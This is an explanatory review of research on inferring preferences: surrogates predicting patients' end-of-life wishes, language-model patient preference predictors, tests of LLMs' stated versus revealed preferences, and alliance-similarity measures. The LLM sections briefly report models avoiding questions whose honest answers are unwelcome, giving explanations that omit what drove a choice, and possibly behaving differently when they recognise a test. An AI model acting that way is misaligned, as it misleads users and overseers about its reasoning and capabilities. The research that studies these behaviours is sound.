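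Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, collected all three answers from 2,750 married couples, most of them in their sixties. One partner in each couple had graduated from a Wisconsin high school in 1957. The researchers asked both partners whether they would want to stop life-prolonging treatment if they had a serious illness and were unlikely to survive, and asked the graduates to predict their spouses' answers. One scenario involved severe pain, and the other involved limited ability to speak, walk or recognise people:

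| | Severe pain | Impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who predicted correctly | 74.1% | 87.0% |
| Correct predictions expected by chance | 68.8% | 85.5% |
| Couples who wanted the same thing for themselves | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| Spouses who wanted to stop treatment | 79.9% | 92.5% |

If the graduates had predicted that their spouses shared their own preferences, they would have done about as well in the impairment scenario and only slightly worse in the pain scenario. They would have done better in both by predicting that every spouse wanted to stop.

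The table does not show how many graduates were right about a spouse who disagreed with them. If all the graduates who shared their spouse's preference about pain predicted it correctly, those who didn't share it would have been right only about one time in nine. The true figure may be higher, since some graduates probably predicted a disagreement where there was none.

Moorman and colleagues also used the answers to both scenarios to estimate each person's underlying preference. The graduates' estimated preferences correlated at 0.85 with their answers about themselves and at 0.74 with their predictions about their spouses. The predictions depended more on what the graduates wanted than on what their spouses wanted.

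Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, examined whether surrogates who wrongly predicted a seriously ill patient's preferences had projected their own wishes for the patient. The surrogate's wishes matched 62.5% of 144 wrong predictions about resuscitation and 88.4% of 294 wrong predictions about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain. We would expect about half to match if surrogates' wishes were evenly split and had no effect on their predictions, so the evidence of projection is much stronger for the second question.

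Projection can be a sensible strategy. When 87% of couples want the same thing, surrogates who project will be right 87% of the time, and those who try to allow for differences may do worse. But surrogates who project will be wrong about patients whose wishes differ from their own, and those patients most need a surrogate who knows them.

Surrogates may also know what a patient wants and choose something else. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships about a burdensome treatment that could save a life but could also leave the patient bedbound or unaware. They varied the treatment's chance of success from 90% to 10%. Each participant said when they would accept it for themselves, when they thought their partner would, and when they would accept it for their partner.

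People predicted that their partners would make much the same choices as they themselves would. But when deciding for a partner, they accepted treatment at a chance of success nearly 5 percentage points lower than they thought the partner would require. The researchers did not question the partners, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions were right. People sometimes departed from their own predictions, however, so a study that judged surrogates' knowledge of a partner's preferences by their decisions would underestimate it.

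People's confidence that they know their partner's wishes is only a rough guide to whether they do. In *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), more than 80% of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well, but the share who were right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. They were most accurate about whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging measures when recovery was unlikely, but about 95% of the sample would refuse them.

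Participants predicted their partner's exact answer, on a four-point scale, for an average of 5.1 of 11 questions about what mattered at the end of life, such as not dying alone. The average rises to 8.6 if "important" and "very important" count as the same answer, as do the two lower points, so accuracy depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the answers. Participants who felt they knew their partner's wishes very well predicted only 0.66 more answers correctly than those who felt they didn't know them well.

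### Whether talking about it helps

The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate when patients had discussed their wishes with them beforehand. Moorman and colleagues found the same for couples. But Clayton and colleagues list five studies in which surrogates did better after hearing patients discuss their values or taking part in other planning. In one of these, with 300 pairs, a detailed conversation nearly doubled the odds of a correct prediction. Most such comparisons are hard to interpret because families who have these conversations may differ from other families in other ways.

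Randomised trials avoid this problem. Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, randomly assigned dialysis clinics either to their usual procedure, in which a social worker handed out written information, or to a structured conversation with the patient and surrogate that typically lasted an hour. The researchers counted each of the 426 pairs as agreeing if both people chose the same goal of care in two scenarios, and "not sure" did not count as a match. Two weeks later, the share of pairs that agreed had risen from 42.4% to 61.0% in the conversation group and from 39.0% to 50.3% in the usual-procedure group.

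This is the best evidence that discussion can help, but it has two weaknesses. The first is missing data. The researchers had follow-up answers from 79% of pairs in the conversation group and 96% in the other. If all the missing pairs had disagreed, 48% of pairs in each group would have agreed, and the benefit would have disappeared. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on the pairs who dropped out.

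The second is that agreement can rise without the surrogate learning anything about the patient's original wishes. An unsure patient may make up her mind during the conversation, or she may adopt her surrogate's view. Either change could be good for the family, but a study of what surrogates know would have to compare their later predictions with what patients said both before and after the conversation.

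A trial of doctor-led conversations, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, had less clear results. Agreement stayed the same or improved on all 12 questions in the group that had the conversation and fell on six in the control group, but the improvement was not statistically significant. It seems likely that a long, structured conversation helps somewhat, while an ordinary chat often does not.

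### Wishes that nobody can check

These studies compare surrogates' predictions with what patients say while they can still answer, although in practice surrogates decide for patients who no longer can. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) points out that researchers cannot find out what treatment a patient wants at that stage, so they use answers to hypothetical questions as a proxy. The paper adds that surrogates may predict less accurately in real cases, when they are grieving or under stress.

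The proxy is less reliable because people's wishes change. Moorman and colleagues cite research in which a quarter of people changed their preferences about life-sustaining treatment within two years, and describe evidence that preferences shift as people become sicker. A surrogate who predicts a healthy patient's answers perfectly may therefore be wrong about what she would choose when ill. A surrogate who seems wrong may have correctly foreseen that the patient would change her mind.

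### Predicting from what other people want

If surrogates know little more than what most people want, a simple rule might replace them. Shalowitz and colleagues tested one based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. Many of the scenarios gave no exact chances, so the researchers counted hopeful descriptions of the prognosis as meeting the 1% threshold and negative ones as falling below it.

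The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than the review's 68%, probably because the comparison used easier scenarios. The rule used no information about the individual patient, not even age or religion, so a surrogate could be right almost four times out of five without any personal knowledge of the patient.

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a more detailed version, which ethicists now call a patient preference predictor. It would look up what people of similar age, sex, education and religion want in similar circumstances. More recently, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as her writing.

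### Predictors built on language models

Early tests of language models as predictors have mostly used discrete-choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical treatments that differ in features such as cost and expected survival. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, created 50 synthetic patients from the responses of people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions. GPT-4 received 28 of the answers and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate test that varied the number of answers it received, its accuracy was 53% with five answers and 64% with ten, and then levelled off.

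Cheng and colleagues describe this accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates. But the surrogates were asked different questions, and a score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the answers were. With five examples, GPT-4's accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from random guessing on a two-option question.

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, used 605 synthetic patients with more varied preferences, each of whom made six choices between donor kidneys. GPT-4 correctly predicted one of a patient's choices 75.5% of the time after seeing one other choice, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five. Its accuracy was already high after one choice, so much of its success may have come from features of a kidney that nearly everyone prefers, such as more years of regular function.

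Synthetic patients limit what these studies can establish. To make the second set, the researchers took a random utility model fitted to real patients' choices, drew a set of tastes from it for each synthetic patient, and used these to generate choices. The only features that influence a synthetic patient's choices are therefore those in the model, so none refuses a transplant for religious reasons or because of a relative's experience. Adding more synthetic patients makes the estimate of accuracy more precise without making the patients more realistic. GPT-4 is also an old system, and newer ones may make better use of the same examples.

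A predictor may score poorly because it makes poor use of a person's earlier choices, even when those choices contain enough information to do better. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of moral choices about who should receive a kidney, language models predicted a person's decisions hardly any better after seeing 20 earlier ones. A small neural network fitted separately to each person's 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also decline to choose.

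Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested AI replicas of real people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered surveys as that person. The replicas matched people's answers to about 69% of questions from the General Social Survey. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.85. Replicas based only on demographic information scored 0.71, so most of the score did not depend on the interviews.

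Dividing the match rate by the retest rate makes it easier to compare questions that people answer more or less consistently, but the resulting score can exceed 1. If someone repeats only 81% of their yes-or-no answers, a replica that always gives the same answer to each question could match up to 89% of them, for a score of about 1.1. A score of 0.85 is therefore further from the best possible result than it would be if the maximum were 1.

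### What a correct prediction establishes

Supporters of personalised predictors argue that they would help doctors respect the wishes of patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Some critics reply that accuracy isn't enough, because respecting a patient's autonomy means acting on her reasons, and a predictor could be right by luck or because of a statistical pattern unrelated to those reasons. Others argue that if there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, doctors can use it directly, and if there isn't, a predictor has nothing personal to work from. This argument seems to overlook scattered evidence, in which a predictor might find a pattern that a tired relative would miss.

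The critics' point about reasons matters for measurement because a predictor can be right about people's choices in familiar cases but wrong when their circumstances change. Suppose two patients refuse a ventilator, one because she fears being a burden and the other because she doesn't trust the hospital. A predictor could be right about both without distinguishing their reasons, and might still predict that the second patient would refuse if she moved to a hospital she trusted. Testing the predictor on questions where different reasons lead to different choices would show whether its accuracy extends beyond familiar cases.

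A predictor could pass such a test without sharing the patient's preferences. A hospital could use it to choose the care she would want, and an insurer could use the same predictions to find patients who are unlikely to object to cheaper care. To find out whether a system that acts for patients shares their preferences, a researcher would have to look at what it chooses for them when it is free to choose something else.

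## Testing what language models say they prefer against what they choose

A language model that chooses treatments for patients can share their preferences only if it has stable preferences of its own. If its choices change whenever someone rewords the question, the result of comparing them with a patient's wishes depends as much on the wording as on the model. Researchers have looked for stable preferences by checking whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, and whether its choices in particular cases match the principles it endorses.

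### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair, the model had to say which outcome it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked A would look indifferent.

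They then fitted a random utility model to each language model's answers. In their version, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one question to the next around an average *μ*(*x*), with a standard deviation of *σ*(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a parrot has 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model picks the kayak 92% of the time. If both are 1, it does so 76% of the time.

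Larger models had more coherent preferences. A model that chose at random would have cyclic preferences (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) in about 25% of sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. Fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

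Larger models' utilities were also more similar to each other. The researchers compared models with politicians less directly, by having Llama 3.3 70B answer as each politician would and placing the results on the same map as the language models. Any apparent agreement between a model and a politician therefore depends on how closely Llama's answers match the ones that politician would give.

An investigator can sometimes find out how often a language model would choose A by asking a question only once. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next word, and treat the gap between two answers' scores as a utility gap. This measures single-word choices precisely, but they note that such choices reflect quick associations rather than deliberation.

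### When "no preference" is an option

The most disputed finding of Mazeika and colleagues concerns human lives. They had models choose between different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives. They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

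Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair of the 11 countries. They conclude that models largely construct their answers in response to the procedure, much as Slovic argues people often do. Two smaller changes to an opinion survey, reversing the order of the options and asking for an option's text instead of its number, also often shifted models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' human answers.

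Mazeika and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The result has at least two explanations. GPT-4o may be indifferent between nationalities, in which case the forced choices recorded only how it breaks ties. Or it may prefer some nationalities but have learned that "no preference" is the socially acceptable answer, as a person who resents immigrants may tell an interviewer that they are welcome. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the choices were hypothetical in both formats.

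Coherence doesn't settle the matter either. A model that broke every tie by picking the country that comes first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and fitted utilities would predict its choices perfectly. Tie-breaking alone would not make a model pass over ten lives for one, so the exchange rate looks like stronger evidence. But the rate also depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is

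exp(difference in *b* / *a*)

An exchange rate of 10 requires a difference in *b* of 2.3 when *a* is 1, but only 0.23 when *a* is 0.1. This rate could therefore come from a strong bias towards one country, or from a slight bias in a model that hardly distinguishes one life from ten. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not re-estimate the exchange rates, so their test neither confirms nor refutes the ten-to-one figure.

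### General principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares a model's general statements with its choices in specific situations. It pairs each of 23 general questions with several scenarios. One question asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the scenarios, the model controlled a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into one other person in one version, or two in another. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered yes to the general question and swerved into one person, but would not swerve into two.

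The researchers estimated how often a model endorses a principle from ten rewordings of the general question, and how often it follows the principle from its choices in the scenarios. Their simpler measure of deviation is the difference between the two:

*D* = |P(principle in scenarios) − P(principle in general)|

The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *q* is the probability of endorsing the principle in general and *p* the probability of following it in the scenarios, the divergence is

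*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

A fall from 90% to 40% and a fall from 75% to 25% both give *D* = 0.5. The divergence is 0.75 for the first and 0.55 for the second, because the first model departed from a firmer statement. If a model endorses a principle in all ten rewordings and then departs from it even once, the divergence is infinite unless the researcher adjusts the probabilities.

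*D* averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the divergence averaged 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. GPT-4.1 deviated most in scenarios about reciprocity, and Gemini in a miscellaneous group that included choosing a partner. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to an average of 84% of the general questions, although it was supposed to choose one of two answers. Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

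Some of these deviations may not be inconsistencies. Someone who thinks that causing a death is three times as bad as allowing one would sacrifice one person to save five but not to save two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is about what people do rather than the model's own preferences. In the matching scenarios, the model was told that it was Peter or Kate and asked which of two people it liked. In a blog post, Lydia Nottingham objects to giving the model a human identity in this way and to treating a forced choice between "he" and "she" for an engineer as evidence of gender bias.

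The dating scenarios showed that a model's explanations can omit what changed its answer. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when answering as Peter and the richer one when answering as Kate. It attributed Kate's choice to compatibility and did not mention her sex, the main thing the researchers had changed.

Human choices also shift with context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether cues about pleasure or practicality affect language models' choice of premium products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a cue about pleasure, such as buying a special treat, as after a practical one. Human shoppers shift in the same direction. If we accept that a person who buys better chocolate as a treat still has preferences about chocolate, we can't deny that a model has preferences merely because its choices shift in the same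 way. But we need to put the person and the model in the same situation before comparing their preferences.

### Why neutral answers raise or destroy the correlation

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how much the apparent gap between what language models say they prefer and what they choose depends on the answers they are allowed to give. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, twice for each of 24 models. They based one ranking on which of two values the model said it put first, and the other on its choices in 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflicted.

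They compared the rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the values' positions in the two lists. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. In some versions of the test, a model could answer "equal preference" or "depends":

| General comparisons | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
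| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When Llama 3.1 405B was allowed to give neutral answers to the general comparisons, the correlation between its stated ranking and its choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Models answered 48% to 100% of these comparisons neutrally, and the researchers excluded those answers from the rankings. Forcing a model to choose between privacy and creativity when it has no settled view adds noise to its ranking. If it can answer "depends" instead, that pair is excluded and the ranking is based on comparisons where its view is clearer.

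In the dilemmas, neutral answers had the opposite effect because many models gave them nearly every time. If a model answers "depends" in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain to rank 16 values, and a few unusual cases can move a value from the top of the list to the bottom. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but the other models still often made too few choices to give a clear signal.

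A correlation near zero is therefore poor evidence that a model's choices contradict its stated preferences. A model that answers "depends" to both the general comparisons and the dilemmas is quite consistent. Its preferences may be incomplete, like those of the woman who cannot rank the destruction of the pyramids against the extinction of the panda. The higher correlation of 0.7 is also limited, since it covers only the preferences that Llama stated. An investigator comparing a model with a person should report how often each is neutral, and on which questions, alongside any correlation between their rankings.

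Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. A few small models became slightly more consistent, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models. Earlier work by Liu and colleagues found that such instructions improved alignment by about 23% with a set of three values and about 4% with a set of six. A list of 16 values may be too long to guide a choice between two actions, especially when several values support each side.

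### Choices that the model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the scenarios in *Alignment Revisited* did not reveal preferences, because the models only said what they would do, such as swerve a car, and did not have to do it. In their experiments, 20 language models chose between two tasks and then had to start work on the one they chose.

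In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a set number of times and doing it twice as many times. Most were more likely to choose the smaller number when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was equivalent to choosing an otherwise similar question instead about 86% of the time. A user who wants to hear unwelcome truths might not notice that such a model's preferences differ from their own, because the model would avoid the subject rather than say anything false.

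More capable models' choices again contained fewer cycles. Part of this trend reflects models' habit of picking an option because of its position, first or second. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position habits, the trend weakened for questions and was no longer clear for occupational tasks. They did not give people the same choices, so the experiments don't show whether people would choose the same tasks as the models. Models that detect a test may also behave differently than they would in ordinary use, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models' ability to recognise evaluations could have influenced their results.

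Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. They used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices held out for testing. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of pieces without being shown what the sponsor had promised.

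The researchers repeated the test with other differences between the prompts:

| Difference between the prompts | Share of pairs in which the first piece won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort or no instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from 50%. The second shows that the models could have done better work, and the last shows that what a sponsor promises can affect quality. The most likely explanation is that the fitted utilities describe how these models choose between outcomes but not how hard they try. The utilities can still be useful, since Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences carried over to their advice about donations, although the effects on task performance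 were mixed or absent.

Preferences can also fail to carry over from one kind of choice to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three recent open models ten established tests of preference, such as dividing money between themselves and a partner, and five tests that the researchers designed. The models also played three games in which private gain conflicted with a shared interest, such as conserving a common resource. All three models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests but almost none in the games, where they also gave less weight to the environment.

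Different beliefs about the partner are unlikely to explain the change, because the researchers told the models what rule the partner would follow. Planning ahead doesn't explain it either, because even in the last round, with no future to plan for, the models kept more for themselves than their test answers predicted. But preferences fitted in one game helped predict choices in the other games. Abels and colleagues therefore found that preferences were more stable across similar situations than between simple tests and games. Someone who wants to know whether a model will share a user's preferences in negotiations should test both in negotiations.

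### Inferring costs from medical decisions

In medicine, an investigator can narrow the question to how a model weighs one kind of mistake against another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The paper covers GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the method will stay useful longer than the scores.

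The method has three steps:

1. Describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that she has the condition.
2. In a separate conversation, describe the same patient and ask for a decision. The model can diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.
3. Find the costs of a false alarm, a missed diagnosis and a deferral that best explain the decisions, given the probabilities.

If the model thinks the patient has the condition with probability *p*, the expected costs are

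diagnose: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm
rule out: *p* × cost of a missed diagnosis
defer: cost of a deferral

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed diagnosis 4 and a deferral 0.5:

| Probability of the condition | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Cheapest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

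With these costs, a consistent agent rules the condition out below 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50% and defers in between. The investigator infers the costs from such thresholds. Because real decisions are noisy, Yamin and colleagues assume the logit formula and choose the costs that make the observed decisions most probable. As in any logit model, only the ratios of the costs are meaningful.

Asking a model for its probabilities separately keeps its beliefs from being mistaken for preferences, as long as the probabilities it reports are the ones it acts on. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% changed the main cost ratios by at most 2.5%, but a systematic error would matter more. Suppose a model rules out the condition whenever it reports a probability below 10%, and a deferral costs 0.5. The fitted cost of a missed diagnosis is then 0.5 / 0.10 = 5. If the model acts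 as though a reported 10% were 20%, the true cost is 0.5 / 0.20 = 2.5.

The researchers also asked each model what the costs should be, both in general and for a particular patient. They scored each set of costs by its consistency with the model's behaviour, meaning the percentage of decisions that were the cheapest ones according to those costs and the model's probabilities:

| Model | Fitted costs | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, for the patient |
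|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |

Fitted costs described every model's decisions better than stated costs did, though the difference was small for Llama. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to explain those decisions. The prompts also asked what the costs *should* be, and a model could answer sensibly without describing its own behaviour. Even so, a hospital could not have relied on GPT-5's or DeepSeek's stated costs to predict that model's decisions.

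A model can be highly consistent without weighing costs carefully. In some tasks, the models deferred on nearly every patient. A model that always defers is perfectly consistent with a deferral cost of almost zero, and its decisions are little evidence of how it compares false alarms with missed diagnoses. This may explain why GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% on diabetes with its fitted costs and 0% with its stated ones.

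The deferrals are open to interpretation. The prompt asked whether the model could make a decision, and the researchers counted "no" as a deferral. A model might answer "no" because it is unsure, without having weighed the downsides of waiting against those of a mistake.

When the decision prompt included the model's own probability estimate from the first step, consistency rose to between 85% and 100%. The models also deferred less, which raised the fitted penalty for deferring. Yamin and colleagues infer that making uncertainty explicit changes a model's effective preferences. Some of the change may instead come from models copying the sample answer that showed them how to format their replies. In the original prompt, that sample said the model could not decide, whereas in the prompts with probabilities it said the model could.

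### Comparing a model's costs with a doctor's

Cost ratios are easier to compare between agents than raw utilities, because each agent's costs are measured against its own cost of a false alarm. Suppose a doctor considers a missed diagnosis ten times as bad as a false alarm, while the model's fitted ratio is 4. Both consider a deferral half as bad as a false alarm:

| | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|
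| Missed diagnosis / false alarm | 10 | 4 |
| Deferral / false alarm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rules out the condition | Below 5% | Below 12.5% |
| Diagnoses the condition | Above 50% | Above 50% |

If the doctor and the model agree about the probabilities, they choose differently only for patients whose risk is between 5% and 12.5%. The doctor would order more tests for these patients, and the model would send them home. By the doctor's standards, sending home a patient with a 10% risk has an expected loss of 10 × 0.10 = 1, compared with 0.5 for ordering more tests. The doctor's regret from following the model is 0.5, or half the loss from a false alarm. Percentage agreement is 80% if a fifth of the clinic's patients are in this range and 100% if none are, even though their preferences still differ.

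Agreement can also be accidental. If the doctor estimates a patient's risk at 4% and the model estimates it at 10%, both will send her home, although they differ about the risk and about how bad each outcome would be. To detect these differences, an investigator has to compare the probabilities as well as the decisions.

It may be better to infer the doctor's ratio from her decisions than to ask her for it, because Ellis and Huang's participants had trouble describing even how they chose between small lotteries. Researchers could show her the same patients as the model, ask for her probabilities and decisions, and use the same method to estimate how bad she considers each outcome. Both sets of estimates would then share the method's assumptions, such as that a deferral is equally bad whether or not the patient is ill. A doctor who thinks that delay is dangerous only for sick patients would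 need a separate estimate for each case.

Once the doctor knows her ratio, she can tell the model to use it. Yamin and colleagues tested this by putting specific costs in the prompt and re-estimating the model's costs from its new decisions. They measured progress towards the requested ratio on a logarithmic scale, so if a model starts at 4 and the doctor asks for 16, reaching 8 counts as halfway.

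The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end close to the target, but its ratios still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, they moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and often stopped short of the target. DeepSeek's ratios moved the wrong way most often, and Llama's were the most likely to overshoot.

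The fitted costs did give some indication of how much an instruction would help. The researchers calculated how far each model's losses should fall if it adopted the requested costs exactly and kept its beliefs. The correlation between these predictions and the actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model actually adopted, although those were estimated from the same decisions that produced the improvement.

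The effect of correcting a model's beliefs was less predictable. When the researchers gave the models accurate probabilities, the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26, because the models' willingness to defer also changed. A doctor who corrects a model's estimates or tells it her costs should therefore check its decisions on new patients before relying on it.

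## Inferring governments' shared interests from votes and alliances

Political scientists have to infer whether two states want the same things from what their governments do in public, chiefly the alliances they sign and the votes they cast at the United Nations. They can't run experiments that offer two governments the same choices, the way researchers can with people and language models. Many theories of war, trade and foreign aid predict that states with similar interests will fight less, trade more and give each other more aid, so testing these theories requires a measure of how similar states' interests are.

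### From rank correlation to S

In 1975 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed comparing states' alliance portfolios using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation. A portfolio lists one state's commitment to every state in the system: 0 for none, 1 for an entente (a loose promise to consult), 2 for a neutrality or non-aggression pact and 3 for a defence pact. A state's commitment to itself is coded as 3. If similar interests lead states to make similar commitments, similar portfolios are evidence of similar interests.

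Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected in 1999 that two states can order their partners alike and still make quite different commitments. Suppose one state has an entente with France and nothing with Spain or Italy, while another has a defence pact with France and ententes with Spain and Italy. Tau-b is 1, although they don't have the same commitment to any of the three. Signorino and Ritter's alternative, S, compares the commitments themselves:

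S = 1 − 2 × Σ|*X*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ| / Σ*d*

*X*ᵢ and *Y*ᵢ are the two states' commitments to state *i*, and *d* is the largest possible difference, which is 3 here. S runs from −1 for portfolios that differ as much as possible to 1 for identical ones. In the example, the differences add up to 4 out of a possible 9, so S is 1 − 8/9, or 0.11.

S became the standard measure, but it can give strange results. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* reworks an example from Signorino and Ritter's article, the alliance portfolios of Germany and Russia in 1914, the year they went to war. Tau-b is 0.03, but S is 0.4, which suggests moderately similar interests. Of the 20 European states in the portfolios, seven had a tie to Germany or Russia, counting those two themselves, and Germany and Russia had different commitments to all seven. S is positive only because of the other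 13, such as Denmark and Portugal, with which neither had an alliance.

Signorino and Ritter suggested giving powerful states more weight. If each state counts in proportion to its share of Europe's military and industrial capabilities, S for Germany and Russia falls to −0.46. But the weights make most countries irrelevant. Häge (2011) points out in *Choice or Circumstance?* that the five largest powers would account for more than half of the calculation in 1985. With such weights, a score for Israel and Jordan in 1950 would depend more on their ties to India than on their ties to Egypt.

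### Alliances that neither state has

Häge's remedy is to correct for chance. His example involves two states, X and Y, in a system of ten, and records only whether an alliance exists:

| | Y allied | Y not allied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X allied | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| X not allied | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

X and Y differ on five of the ten states, so S is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. X has ties with 30% of states and Y with 40%, so by chance they would differ on 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% of them. Therefore

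kappa = 1 − 0.50/0.46 = −0.09

They disagree slightly more than expected by chance. S fits the same formula if expected disagreement is fixed at 50%, as if each state decided whether to sign each treaty by flipping a coin.

The gap between the two scores can be much larger. In three more of Häge's examples, the states disagree on 40% of the system, so S is always 0.2:

| Share of states each is allied with | S | Kappa |
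|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% and 20% | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

In the second row, the states share no allies, so their portfolios are as different as they can be for states with so few allies. In the third row, the states' portfolios are as similar as their different numbers of allies allow.

Real alliances are scarce, so this matters in practice. Häge calculated scores for Britain from 1950 to 1990. Throughout the period, S put Britain considerably closer to China than to the United States, and it often put Britain about as close to the Soviet Union as to the United States. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. In a system of 100 states, let Britain have 15 allies, the United States 40, including all of Britain's, and China two, neither of them Britain's:

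| | Allies of both | Allies of only one | Allies of neither | S | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and United States | 15 | 25 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Britain and China | 0 | 17 | 83 | 0.66 | −0.04 |

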